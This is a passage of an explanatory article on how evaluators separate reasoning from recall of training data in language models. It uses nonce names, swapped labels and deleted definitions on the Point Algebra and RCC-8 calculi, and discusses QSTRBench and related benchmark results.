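# Separating Reasoning from Recall in Language Model Evaluations: Nonce Names, Swapped Labels and Deleted Definitions

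## What the controls are meant to separate

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, to measure what these models can do. Many benchmarks cover formal subjects such as logic, planning and programming, because a short list of definitions determines the right answer and another program can grade the responses. But many public papers, textbooks and code repositories contain their definitions, worked examples and sometimes the answers themselves, and a model has probably seen some of this material in training.

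When a model correctly answers a published formal task, it may have worked out the answer from the definitions in the prompt (the text it receives). Or it may have relied on recall, which means drawing the answer, or a fact needed for it, from training data rather than the prompt. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the model on unpublished definitions, where a remembered answer is no help. To tell the two apart, evaluators use controls, which are altered versions of a question that should either make recall useless without changing the reasoning, or make the reasoning useless without changing what can be recalled.

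### The Point Algebra

The running example is the Point Algebra, a formal system small enough to set out in full. It goes back to Vilain and Kautz's *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning* (1986) and describes the order of moments in time. It is a calculus, here meaning a small set of relations with fixed rules for combining them. Exactly one of its three relations holds between any two moments. A moment x is before y if x is strictly earlier, equal to y if they coincide, and after y if x is strictly later.

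Suppose we know how x stands to y and how y stands to z. The composition of those two relations is the set of relations that can then hold between x and z. In symbols, r ∘ s contains a relation t whenever some moments x, y and z exist with x r y, y s z and x t z. Three relations give nine compositions:

| x to y | y before z | y equal to z | y after z |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | before | before | before, equal or after |
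| equal | before | equal | after |
| after | before, equal or after | after | after |

Most cells are obvious, but the two that allow any relation are less so. Suppose x is two o'clock and y is five o'clock, so x is before y. If y is after z, z could be one, two or three o'clock, and x would be after, equal to or before z respectively.

Tests of such calculi also use two other operations. The converse of a relation is the relation that holds when x and y are swapped. If x is before y, then y is after x, so *before* and *after* are converses of each other, and *equal* is its own converse. The conceptual neighbourhood of a relation is the set of relations that could immediately follow it if x or y moved continuously. If x moves along the time line from before y to after y, it has to pass through y, so *equal* is the only neighbour of *before* and of *after*, and both are neighbours of *equal*.

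*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tests language models on nine calculi of space and time. It includes fifteen questions on Point Algebra, with nine on compositions, three on converses and three on neighbourhoods. Scoring is by exact match, so a partly right set gets no credit. Of the 33 model set-ups tested, 16 answered all fifteen questions correctly.

That result may come from reasoning, but it could also come from recall, because the Point Algebra has been a textbook case for forty years. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) uses it as the first worked example and explains its converses and compositions, and *The Largest Tractable Subclass of Multi-Scale Allen Temporal Reasoning* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) prints the whole nine-cell table. Cohn and Blackwell themselves expect that papers on these calculi were in the training data, though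 they add that tables and diagrams may be hard for a training procedure to process.

### Five routes to the same answer

One cell of the table can be posed as a question: if x is before y and y is after z, which relations can hold between x and z? The right answer is all three, and a model could reach it in at least five ways.

The model could recall the answer. It could have seen the table, or a sentence to the same effect, in training, and now respond to the pair "before, after" with "any of the three" without using the supplied definitions, the statements in the prompt of what each symbol means in this task. The same worry applies well beyond calculi of time. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) studies benchmarks for TLA⁺, a language engineers use to specify how a software system may behave. The reference solutions come from public GitHub repositories, so a high score may measure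 recall as well as skill.

The model could recall from training what "before" and "after" mean and reason from those definitions, working through the cases much as in the clock example. This is real inference, but the premises did not come from the prompt. It counts as a success if the test is meant to show whether the model can reason about time at all, but not if the test is for whether the model follows the definitions it receives.

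It could reason from the supplied definitions, which is what the benchmark's designers usually hope to measure.

A model given a task disguised with new names could still recognise it from its structure or wording, and then rely on recall. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model was given Blocksworld, a classic block-stacking puzzle, with its vocabulary replaced. Under most replacement vocabularies it used 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution. When the new names were random strings, it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the strings back and finished in about 2,000. Natural languages can also be hard to disguise. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao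 (2026) showed three models sixteen translated sentences from each of 195 unnamed languages. The models still named between 59% and 80% of the languages.

Finally, the model could guess from the format. The answer to a composition question is a non-empty set of relations, and n relations form 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so Cohn and Blackwell put the guess rate at 1/(2ⁿ − 1). The Point Algebra has three relations, so the rate is one in seven, and guessing would get about 1.3 of the nine compositions right on average. The answer to a converse question is a single relation, so the guess rate is one in three.

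These rates assume guessing without a strategy, but even a simple strategy can score higher. In the Point Algebra, a program that always repeated the first relation in the question would get five of the nine compositions right without using the relations' meanings. Strategies can score higher still when some answers are more common than others. In the language test of Zhang and colleagues, choosing each grammatical feature's most common value worldwide gives the right answer to 60.5% of the core questions. A "better than chance" result is therefore weak evidence unless we know which baseline it beat.

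### One question in four versions

Three controls recur in this literature: renaming, deletion and swapping. The four versions below show the same question in its ordinary form and then under each control. They adapt Cohn and Blackwell's prompts for RCC-8 (a calculus of eight relations between regions of space) to the Point Algebra, and reuse three of the prompts' invented words.

- Usual names, with definitions. "x before y" means that x is strictly earlier than y; "x equal y" means that they are the same moment; "x after y" means that x is strictly later. If x before y and y after z, which relations can hold between x and z? Correct answer: before, equal and after.
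- Nonce names. "x veniend y" means that x is strictly earlier than y; "x extrave y" means that they are the same moment; "x sistion y" means that x is strictly later. If x veniend y and y sistion z, which relations can hold between x and z? Correct answer: veniend, extrave and sistion.
- Definitions deleted. The Point Algebra is a calculus of three relations between moments in time. If x before y and y after z, which relations can hold between x and z? Correct answer: before, equal and after.
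- Names swapped. "x before y" means that they are the same moment; "x equal y" means that x is strictly earlier than y; "x after y" means that x is strictly later. If x before y and y after z, which relations can hold between x and z? Correct answer: after.

A nonce word is an invented word with no established meaning. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark on revising conclusions when new facts arrive, gives the usual reason for using such words: they carry no prior associations, so a model cannot answer from remembered knowledge of the world. In *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, Cohn and Blackwell (2024) disguised the names in RCC-8 with the same aim, to find out how much a model relies on what it learned about those names in training.

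The nonce and swapped prompts in QSTRBench also replace the name of the calculus with "the calculus of interest in this question", since the real name would reveal which calculus is being tested. The deleted version keeps the real name because it tests what a model can do from memory.

Renaming leaves the formal task unchanged because the rules of a calculus don't depend on how its names are spelled. "Before" labels the set of pairs of moments in which the first is earlier. Labeling that set "veniend" instead changes neither the pairs in it nor what follows from them, so the reasoning in the clock example still holds. Let ρ be a one-to-one map from old names to new ones. Then the composition of ρ(r) and ρ(s) is the result of applying ρ to every member of r ∘ s, and substituting the new names turns any proof about the old names into a proof about the new ones. *IsoSci* (2026), a benchmark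 of paired science problems, uses a broader version of this idea that maps facts rather than only labels. Two of its problems match if a one-to-one map between the facts they require turns the solution of one into the solution of the other.

The argument holds only if the map never gives two relations the same name and applies everywhere, including the definitions, the question and the answer key. For TLA⁺, a program can check the renamed tasks. Bisharat and colleagues kept only the tasks whose reference solutions still passed the language's parser and its model checker, a tool that explores every state a small instance of the system can reach.

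Formally, a swap is also a relabelling, but it reuses the old labels in the wrong places, so a name's published meaning conflicts with the supplied one. Not every swap changes the correct answers, though. Exchanging "before" and "after" in the Point Algebra leaves the composition table unchanged, because the same rules hold when time is reversed. A model that ignored the new definitions would still get all nine compositions right. A useful swap has to involve "equal", so the example exchanges it with "before".

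### What each route predicts

With that swap in place, the recall-only score is what a model would get if it ignored the prompt's definitions and answered perfectly from the published meanings. For the nine compositions, this score is three. The model would still be right on the questions that compose a relation with itself: before with before, equal with equal, and after with after. No rearrangement of the three names can lower this score, because in this calculus every relation composed with itself gives itself. On the six converse and neighbourhood questions, the recall-only score is zero.

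The table shows how many of the nine compositions a model would get right if it followed each route without error. Where a control blocks a route, we assume that the model guesses at random.

| Version | Route it aims to block | Recall by name | Reasoning from supplied definitions | Recognition, then recall | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual names, with definitions | none | 9 | 9 | does not arise | 1.3 |
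| Nonce names | recall by name | 1.3 | 9 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Definitions deleted | reasoning from supplied definitions | 9 | 1.3 | does not arise | 1.3 |
| Names swapped | recall by name | 3 | 9 | 9 | 1.3 |

Recalling the answer and recalling the definitions share a column because they predict the same scores under all three controls. The controls therefore can't distinguish a model that remembers the table from one that remembers the definitions and works out the answer from them. Nonce names and swapped labels also can't distinguish reasoning from recognition. A model that recognizes the Point Algebra in the supplied definitions can translate the question into the usual names, recall the answer and translate it back, and it will score nine. Evidence of recognition has to come from elsewhere, such as the model naming the task in its written reasoning, or a solution as short as the one Kharlapenko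 and colleagues noticed.

Nonce names and swapped labels should produce different errors. A model has nothing to recall about "veniend", so recall should not lead it to any particular wrong answer. Under the swap, a model that relies on the names' familiar meanings should give one specific wrong answer, in the example "before, equal and after" where only "after" is right, so that error suggests recall. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies a similar logic to mathematics problems. A model that reasons should change its answer when an edit alters the problem's meaning and keep it when the problem is only paraphrased. A model that relies on memory may repeat the memorised answer even when the meaning has changed, and a paraphrase may cause it to fail.

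Deleting the definitions is a weak test in the running example because "before" is an ordinary English word, which a model can understand without knowing the Point Algebra. The test is stronger for RCC-8, where a relation's usual name may be an abbreviation such as NTPP, for "nontangential proper part". A correct answer without definitions then suggests that the model learned the relation from the specialist literature.

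A model may also score low on a swapped task because it never took in the new definitions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compares familiar tasks with versions under altered rules. It guards against this problem with a "comprehension check", a much easier question whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For the swapped Point Algebra, one might ask which name applies to two moments that coincide. A model that answers "equal" has not registered the swap, so its failures on the compositions are weak evidence of whether it can compose.

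### The assumption behind reading a drop

In practice, models rarely score exactly nine or three. They typically do well with the usual names and somewhat worse with new ones, and the evaluator takes the difference as a measure of recall. This assumes that the renamed task is as hard as the original. Bisharat and colleagues state that assumption outright before testing it, and Wu and colleagues attach the same condition to their own comparisons.

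A line of arithmetic shows where the assumption enters. Let A be the model's accuracy with the usual names and R its accuracy after renaming. Let P be the accuracy it would have with the usual names if it could use nothing but the supplied definitions. Then

A − R = (A − P) + (P − R).

A − P is the accuracy that recall adds. If the model does not recognise the renamed task, P − R is the accuracy lost to the new names, which even a model with nothing to remember would lose. Evaluators usually assume this loss is zero and attribute the whole drop to recall, although nobody observes P directly. If a model falls from nine correct compositions to six, an evaluator who makes this assumption concludes that three of the nine rested on memory. Without the assumption, the model may have reasoned its way to all nine, then lost track of which invented word meant "earlier" in the renamed version.

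## Nonce names for spatial relations

New names have little room to lower scores on the Point Algebra, since about half the model set-ups in QSTRBench answer every question about it correctly. Cohn and Blackwell first tried nonce names on RCC-8, a harder calculus that describes how two regions of space can be related.

### The eight relations of RCC-8

The regions can be pictured as areas on a map. Exactly one of eight relations holds between any two of them. The last two columns give the nonce words Cohn and Blackwell used for each relation in 2024 and in QSTRBench.

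| Symbol | Name | Meaning | 2024 | QSTRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | disconnected | x and y do not touch | fablon | asharge |
| EC | externally connected | x and y touch but share no interior | narkil | veniend |
| PO | partially overlapping | x and y share some area, and neither is part of the other | quonty | therine |
| TPP | tangential proper part | x is inside y and touches y's boundary | zorpin | mustide |
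| NTPP | nontangential proper part | x is inside y and does not touch y's boundary | lufrex | delizzy |
| TPPi | inverse of TPP | y is inside x and touches x's boundary | dregly | influed |
| NTPPi | inverse of NTPP | y is inside x and does not touch x's boundary | piflox | sistion |
| EQ | equal | x and y coincide | womfer | extrave |

Composition works as in the Point Algebra, but takes more thought. For example, if a park borders a town (park EC town) and the town lies inside a country without touching its border (town NTPP country), the problem is to work out which relations can hold between the park and the country.

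The park and the town share a boundary point, and that point lies in the country's interior, because the whole town does. RCC-8 regions have no stray points or lines, so some of the park's interior lies next to the shared point. The park and the country therefore overlap, which rules out DC and EC. If the country were part of the park, the town would be too, but the park and the town share no interior. That rules out EQ, TPPi and NTPPi. The other three relations are all possible, since the park can cross the country's border (PO), touch it from inside (TPP) or lie inside without touching it (NTPP).

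Longer problems combine several such sets. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) uses the same composition in an example with a fourth region. On the map, suppose the park also partially overlaps a lake that touches the country only from outside. Composing PO with EC leaves DC, EC, PO, TPPi or NTPPi between the park and the country. Only PO is in both sets, so the park must cross the country's border.

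### The 2024 experiments

In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell asked six models, all released between January and June of that year, composition questions. They left out EQ (equality) because they expected its compositions to be trivial, which left seven relations and 49 compositions. Each model answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation, giving 1,470 answers per model.

The prompt with the usual names identified the relations as part of RCC-8 and defined each one in a sentence. For the nonce version, Cohn and Blackwell removed the sentence about RCC-8 and replaced the names with eight words ChatGPT had made up. The definitions otherwise stayed the same. The park question becomes "If narkil(x,y) and lufrex(y,z), what are the possible relations between x and z?" The right answer is quonty, zorpin and lufrex.

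They scored the answers with the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit. If A is the set of relations in the model's answer and B is the correct set, the score is the number of relations in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

For the park question, an answer of PO and TPP scores 2/3, because it misses one of three relations. An answer with all three correct relations plus EC scores 3/4. In one real case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to compose DC with DC, which allows all eight relations. It listed eight but swapped x and z in two of them, so those two repeated relations already on the list. It scored 0.75 for naming six distinct relations out of eight.

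The second task asked for the conceptual neighbours of a relation, with regions allowed to change shape as well as move. These are the average scores on both tasks:

| Model | Compositions, usual names | Compositions, nonce names | Neighbours, usual names | Neighbours, nonce names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
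| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Guess rate | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Every model did worse on compositions when the relations had nonce names, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below the level expected from guessing. On neighbours, Llama 3 70B lost more than half its score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not drop. Cohn and Blackwell found the neighbour results striking and took them as a sign that all the models except Claude were closer to a "parrot" than to a reasoner. The word comes from a critique of language models as systems that recombine text without understanding it.

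The scoring is one reason to be careful with that reading. Partial credit makes weak results look better than they are. Claude's 0.69 on compositions corresponds to only 35% fully correct answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.33 to 3%. The guess rate is also a low bar. By a count over the composition table, a program that listed all eight relations every time would average 0.45 on the 49 questions. Four of the six models beat that score with the usual names, but only Claude and Gemini do with nonce names. Scores near 0.45 therefore show little reasoning or memory, and a drop of a few hundredths between two of them is weak evidence about either.

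Cohn and Blackwell also suspect that the literature rarely or never describes the neighbours of RCC-8 relations in text, since authors usually draw them as a diagram. If so, the models had little to recall about neighbours, yet the names mattered most for neighbours.

The new names may have made the task harder for a reason unrelated to training data. The usual symbols show how the relations are connected, since TPPi looks like the inverse of TPP and NTPP looks like a variant of it. "Dregly" and "zorpin" don't resemble each other, so the model has to track the connection from the definitions alone. This mattered more than usual in the 2024 prompt, which defined TPPi(x,y) only as "the same as TPP(y,x)". Even with the usual names, models tended to leave out the inverse relations.

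The choice of nonce words could also affect the results. After running the experiments, Cohn and Blackwell discovered that "fablon", their nonce name for "disconnected" (DC), is a real word for a sticky-backed fabric, which is an unlucky match. Their appendix lists the most common answers of the best and worst models, which can be checked for an effect. Among compositions whose first relation is DC, EC, PO or TPP, 22 have DC in the correct answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's most common answer left out DC in one of these with the usual names and in 15 with nonce names. Claude's left it out in one with the usual names and in two with nonce names. The word may have misled GPT-3.5 Turbo, or the model may simply have stopped defaulting to DC, its most frequent prediction under the usual names. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only one set of nonce words. Its thirty repeats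 measure how much a model's answers vary, not how much the result depends on the words.

In a third task, Cohn and Blackwell asked the models for a single preferred relation and compared their answers with the choices of German and Mongolian speakers in an earlier psychological study. Nonce names made little difference in this task. The six models' average score fell from 0.49 to 0.46, and the scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did not change.

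### QSTRBench

By May 2026, Cohn and Blackwell had extended the work to nine calculi in QSTRBench. Besides the Point Algebra and RCC-8, it covers intervals of time, compass directions and several other ways of describing regions. The calculi have between 3 and 25 relations, 102 in total. Each relation gets one converse question and one neighbour question, and each pair of relations within a calculus gets a composition question. This makes 102 + 102 + 1,602 = 1,806 core questions.

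Cohn and Blackwell also replaced the Jaccard index, which they now consider too generous, with exact-match accuracy. They argue that a language model meant to replace conventional programs for these calculi should meet the same standard as those programs, which get every question right if someone translates it into their notation.

Scores rose quickly even under the stricter rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6% of the core questions right, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, got 92% with its reasoning effort set to high. No model answered every RCC-8 question correctly. GPT-5 did best, with 74, 75 and 77 of 80 right in three runs, and only one of its 14 mistakes was on a composition. Across all nine calculi, only five model set-ups correctly answered every composition involving the equality relation, which the 2024 study had left out as trivial.

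The best scores came with long written reasoning. GPT-5 averaged 4,149 tokens per question and scored 90%. GPT-5.1, which adjusts the length of its reasoning to the question, averaged 24 tokens and scored 22%. A model that had memorised the composition tables should not need thousands of tokens to recall an entry. But these are two different models, and long reasoning might also help a model retrieve what it has memorised.

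An extended version of the benchmark asks each core question with the usual symbols for the relations, with ordinary words such as "disconnected", and with nonce words. It also puts the relation either before the two variables, as in DC(x,y), or between them, as in x DC y. This gives six versions of each question, or 10,836 questions in total. Further variants delete, reorder or swap the definitions, or replace them with diagrams. The extended benchmark was too expensive to run on every model, so the comparison of accuracy across naming styles covers only o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024.

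The nonce words came from a more careful procedure than in 2024:

1. Record which three-letter sequences occur in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, and how often.
2. Build a string one letter at a time, choosing each letter at random according to how often it follows the previous two in the novel. After "th", for example, "e" is a likely choice.
3. Discard the string unless it has exactly seven letters.
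4. Discard it if it is too close to a real word. The measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. A nonce word must be at least two edits away from every word in the dictionary of Hunspell, a spelling checker.

The string "husbend" would fail the last step because it is one edit from "husband", while "sistion" passes because it is two edits from "section". The results look like English and are easy to tell apart, although some keep traces of their origin, such as "delizzy", which contains the nickname of the novel's heroine. A real word missing from the Hunspell dictionary could still get through the filter, as "fablon" did when ChatGPT made up the words.

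With these words, the names made little difference to o1's accuracy on most calculi. On RCC-8, the naming style with the lowest accuracy, 71%, was ordinary English words placed between the variables. In 2024, by contrast, nonce names lowered every model's composition score. The models, prompts, words and scoring all changed in between, so it isn't possible to say which change removed the drop.

On RCC-22, o1 was most accurate with nonce names. This calculus has 22 relations and is much less well known than RCC-8. It subdivides DC and EC by whether one region sits in a hollow of the other, as a spoon might sit in a cup. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that o1 may do slightly better when it has to reason and can't rely on its training data, but they don't claim to know why.

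Another possible explanation is that the original names are harder to use. RCC-22 has long and very similar names, such as OUTSIDE_OUTSIDEi_DC and P-INSIDE_OUTSIDEi_DC, and the relation abbreviated as PPE takes nine tokens to write, compared with an average of 1.75 for RCC-8 names. Models get these names wrong. GPT-5.2 gave RCC-8 names in place of RCC-22 names 11 times, and another model produced the non-existent PINSIDE_INSII_DC. A short, distinctive nonce word may be easier to handle. If so, in the notation of the previous section, A − R is negative because P − R is negative, which means that renaming helps even a model with nothing to recall. If new names can make a task easier, a score could also stay level after renaming because the easier names offset a loss of recall.

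The answers o1 gave also differed between versions of the questions on which its accuracy was similar. Cohn and Blackwell measured how closely its answers agreed across versions of the same question. Moving the relation from before the variables to between them changed the answers little. Switching between symbols, words and nonce words changed them more, so o1 made different mistakes with each. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since it would have affected the comparison between positions just as much. The names evidently influenced how o1 reached its answers, even where they barely changed its total score.

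In questions about compass directions, Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote more when the answer was an intermediate direction such as northeast than when it was a main one such as north. Cohn and Blackwell think the model treats northeast as north and east combined, which adds a step. The pattern held to some extent with nonce names, where nothing in the spelling links northeast to north, though answers of "south" did not fit it. This suggests that at least part of the extra length came from the meanings of the directions.

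### What the nonce prompts leave in place

The nonce prompts in QSTRBench still contain plenty of wording from which a model could recognise the task. Although o1's results suggest that it worked from the supplied definitions and didn't need the familiar names, recognising the task could also have helped it.

For RCC-8, the nonce prompt still introduces a calculus of "non-empty regular closed regions" with eight relations, and it lists the same definitions in the same order as the ordinary prompt. In the first definition, asharge(x,y) holds when x and y are "disconnected" and their boundaries do not meet, so the relation's standard name is still there. The other definitions keep "part of" and the distinction between intersecting and non-intersecting boundaries, which separates TPP from NTPP. A model that knows RCC-8 could match each nonce word to its usual symbol and answer from memory.

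The control therefore shows that o1 does not depend on the strings "DC" or "NTPP", but not that it could do as well with a calculus it had never encountered.

A stronger disguise would change the definitions as well as the names but keep the answers the same. QSTRBench happens to include something close to this, the nine-intersection model (9IM). 9IM is a separate published calculus whose eight relations correspond one to one with those of RCC-8 and have the same converses and compositions. But it defines them with a matrix that records which of the nine intersections between the interiors, boundaries and exteriors of two regions are empty.

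GPT-5.2 with high reasoning handled this change well, getting two of 192 composition answers wrong in 9IM over three runs, against one in RCC-8. Many other models did much worse in 9IM. On converse questions, usually the easiest kind, 25 of the 33 model set-ups answered everything correctly in RCC-8, but only nine did in 9IM. The form of the definition clearly mattered for these models. However, testing with 9IM does not rule out recall. 9IM also appears in the literature, with its own names for the relations, so GPT-5.2 could have recalled its compositions as easily as those of RCC-8.

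### Learning nonce words from examples

The nonce prompts so far define every new word in plain English. In *DecompSR*, McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025) removed the definitions and had models learn the words from worked examples. Each question is a short story about objects on a grid. Each sentence places one object relative to another, and the model has to say in which of eight directions one object lies from another. To answer, it has to chain together k sentences, where k ranges from 1 to 100.

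In the nonce version, invented words replace the directions in the story. The prompt first shows five solved stories, 25 sentences in all, each in nonce words and then again in English. The sentence "XAV is to the writent of XH", for example, corresponds to "XAV is positioned right to XH". The model then gets a new story in nonce words only and has to answer in English. These are the shares of correct answers:

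| k | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonce | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Six of the eight drops are 0.26 or more, while the largest drop on RCC-8 compositions in 2024 was 0.11. The other two of the eight, 0.15 and 0.11, are for GPT-4o at five and ten sentences, where its accuracy in English was already low. With eight possible answers, random guessing would score about 0.13, so GPT-4o scored close to chance as soon as it had to combine two sentences. McPheat and colleagues conclude that the models lack systematicity, by which they mean the ability to use newly learned parts in new combinations.

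The first row suggests a different explanation, that both models had trouble with the vocabulary even when there was nothing to combine. When k is 1, the model only has to translate one sentence, or translate it and reverse the direction, so the question works like the comprehension check that Wu and colleagues recommend. GPT-4o failed it 63% of the time, and o4-mini 49%.

Nonce words may not have impaired o4-mini's ability to compose relations at all. When stories grew from one sentence to five, its accuracy fell to about 66% of its starting value in English (0.65 out of 0.99) and about 67% with nonce words (0.34 out of 0.51). At ten sentences, the figures were 53% and 51%. o4-mini lost roughly the same proportion of its accuracy on longer stories in either vocabulary, as one would expect if the whole difference between the two came from not having learned the words. The evidence is limited,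 since o4-mini did the nonce version only once, with 200 questions at each length.

The prompt itself also made the words hard to learn. Each basic direction has two words, such as "writent" and "voure" for "right", and the prompt doesn't explain this. Three of the 25 translations also conflict with the rest. "Voure" once corresponds to the 6:00 position on a clock face, which is below. "Meanion unclust", which should mean "below and to the left", once corresponds to "over". "Picited" means directly above in one story and northeast in another. A careful reader could treat these conflicts as errors and go with the majority, but a model might also answer wrongly because it took the examples at face value.

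McPheat and colleagues also tried nonce names for the objects, leaving the directions in English. Accuracy barely changed for either model. The objects' ordinary names are already arbitrary labels such as XJT, and the model doesn't need to know what they mean to solve the problem. The large drops appeared only when the model had to work out what the new words meant, so unfamiliar strings alone were not enough to cause them.

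## Deleted, reordered and swapped definitions in RCC-8

Nonce names leave the definitions in place, so a model can still recognise RCC-8 from the wording of the definitions. Cohn and Blackwell therefore also wrote versions of the RCC-8 questions in QSTRBench that delete the definitions, list them in reverse order, attach them to the wrong names, or replace them with diagrams or formulas.

Every version contains the same 80 questions: 64 compositions (this time including EQ), eight converses and eight conceptual neighbourhoods. Cohn and Blackwell ran each version three times on o1, which gives 240 answers per version. They compared the versions only on o1, the most expensive model in the study. One run of the 1,806 core questions cost about $560 with o1, compared with $77 with GPT-5.2 on high reasoning effort.

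| Version | Relation names | Prompt names RCC-8? | Definitions | o1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | usual | yes | none | 0.81 |
| Reordered | usual | yes | in words, in reverse order | little change |
| Swapped | usual, but exchanged | no | in words | 0.80 |
| Diagrams | usual | yes | text diagrams | little change |
| Diagrams with nonce names | nonce | no | text diagrams | 0.53 |
| Formulas | usual | yes | logical symbols | little change |
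| Formulas in LaTeX | usual | yes | typesetting code | 0.65 |

"Little change" marks the versions that Cohn and Blackwell do not list among those with a noticeable effect on accuracy.

### Deletion

The deleted version still introduces RCC-8 by name, as a calculus of eight relations between regions, but defines none of them. One question is which relations are possible between x and z if DC(x,y) and DC(y,z). The answer is all eight, and since the prompt never lists their names, o1 has to recall the other seven as well as what DC means.

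o1 got 81% of these questions right, or about 65 of the 80. Guessing would get one or two. What o1 had learned about RCC-8 in training was therefore enough for a high score.

As in the Point Algebra, deleting the definitions can't show whether o1 recalled entries of the composition table or recalled only the eight definitions and worked out each answer from them. *An Evaluation of ChatGPT-4's Qualitative Spatial Reasoning Capabilities in RCC-8* (Cohn, 2023) prints the table in full.

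With the definitions in the prompt, GPT-5.2 on high effort used an average of 132 reasoning tokens on RCC-8 questions involving EQ, 686 on those involving DC and 1,267 on those involving TPPi. These differences suggest that GPT-5.2 worked the answers out, since recalling a table entry should take about the same effort whatever the relation. However, this result comes from a different model and prompt, and a poorly remembered entry might also take longer to retrieve.

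Deleting the definitions had a very different effect in *Can Large Reasoning Models Reason about Spatial Relations?* (Gardelakos, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which tested compositions in a calculus of compass directions between regions. The calculus divides the plane around a region into nine tiles, a central box called B and one tile for each of the eight directions. OpenAI's o3 had an average Jaccard score of 99.66% with the definitions and 21.27% without them. Three other models scored between 16% and 22% without the definitions. Gardelakos and colleagues concluded that the models had no prior knowledge of this calculus.

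That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because a score of 21% is too low for a model that merely lacks the technical definitions. By a count over the correct answers, a program that listed all nine relations every time would score 31%. A model that knew only the everyday meaning of the directions, and treated the regions as points, would score 79%. It would go wrong on questions such as "x is west of y and y is north of z". For points the answer is northwest, but for regions it is northwest or north, because y may be narrower than z. (o3 gave the point answer to this question once, even with the definitions.)

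Deleting the definitions may also have removed the end of the background text, which listed the nine possible answers and said that one or more of them could be right. If so, B appeared only in questions that had it as a premise, with no explanation of what it meant. This can't account for the whole drop, since the questions still used the plural "possible relations", and three of the four models always got B followed by B right. The deleted version in QSTRBench doesn't list the names either, but it identifies the calculus and asks explicitly for every possible relation.

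Gardelakos and colleagues did not try deletion on RCC-8 because the compass results were so poor. Given o1's score, the RCC-8 result might have been quite different.

### Reordering

In the reordered version, the definitions run from NTPPi to DC instead of from DC to NTPPi. Nothing else changes, so a model should score the same as before whether it reasons from the definitions or recalls by name. A drop would suggest another cause, such as the model taking in the first definition better than the last or relying on a familiar passage of text. o1's accuracy changed little.

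However, reversing the order mainly tests the effect of position and provides little evidence about memorised text, because the ordinary prompt already departs from the order common in the literature. It puts EQ second and EC fifth, whereas Cohn's 2023 prompt started with DC, EC and PO and ended with EQ.

### Swaps that change no answer

Swapping definitions is more informative than deleting or reordering them, as long as the swap changes the correct answers. Whether it does depends on the calculus and on which names are swapped.

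Let σ take each name to the usual name of its new meaning. If "before" now means that two moments coincide, then σ(before) = equal. Suppose a question asks for the composition of relations named a and b. A model that recalls by name will answer a ∘ b from the published table. To answer correctly, it has to compose the new meanings, σ(a) ∘ σ(b), and then report the result in the swapped names. The two answers agree exactly when

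σ(a ∘ b) = σ(a) ∘ σ(b).

In the Point Algebra, this equation holds for every pair of names if "before" and "after" are swapped, because the rules are the same when time is reversed. The answers to the converse and neighbourhood questions also stay the same, so a model that ignored the new definitions would score fifteen out of fifteen.

If "before" and "equal" change places, six of the nine compositions get new answers:

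| Question | Published answer | Answer under the swap |
|---|---|---|
| before, then equal | before | equal |
| before, then after | before, equal or after | after |
| equal, then before | before | equal |
| equal, then after | after | before, equal or after |
| after, then before | before, equal or after | after |
| after, then equal | after | before, equal or after |

The difference arises because equality leaves any relation composed with it unchanged. After the swap, equality is called "before".

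RCC-8 has no counterpart to the harmless swap. A swap that changed no composition would have to preserve the number of relations in every answer. Composing a relation with itself allows eight relations for DC and PO, six for EC, two for TPP and TPPi, and one for NTPP, NTPPi and EQ, so names could only change places within these groups. EQ has to keep its name, as the only relation that leaves all others unchanged. Three possible exchanges remain, and each one fails:

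- TPP with TPPi. TPP followed by TPPi allows six relations, but TPPi followed by TPP allows four.
- NTPP with NTPPi. TPP followed by NTPP allows one relation, but TPP followed by NTPPi allows five.
- DC with PO. DC followed by TPP allows five relations, but PO followed by TPP allows three.

The first comparison establishes that TPP keeps its name, and the last two rely on that. Every swap in RCC-8 therefore changes at least some answers, though possibly not many.

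### The recall-only score for RCC-8

Cohn and Blackwell exchanged the names in four pairs: DC with PO, EC with EQ, TPP with NTPPi, and NTPP with TPPi. The swapped prompt gives each name this meaning:

| Name | Meaning in the swapped prompt | Usual name for that meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DC | x and y share some area, and neither is part of the other | PO |
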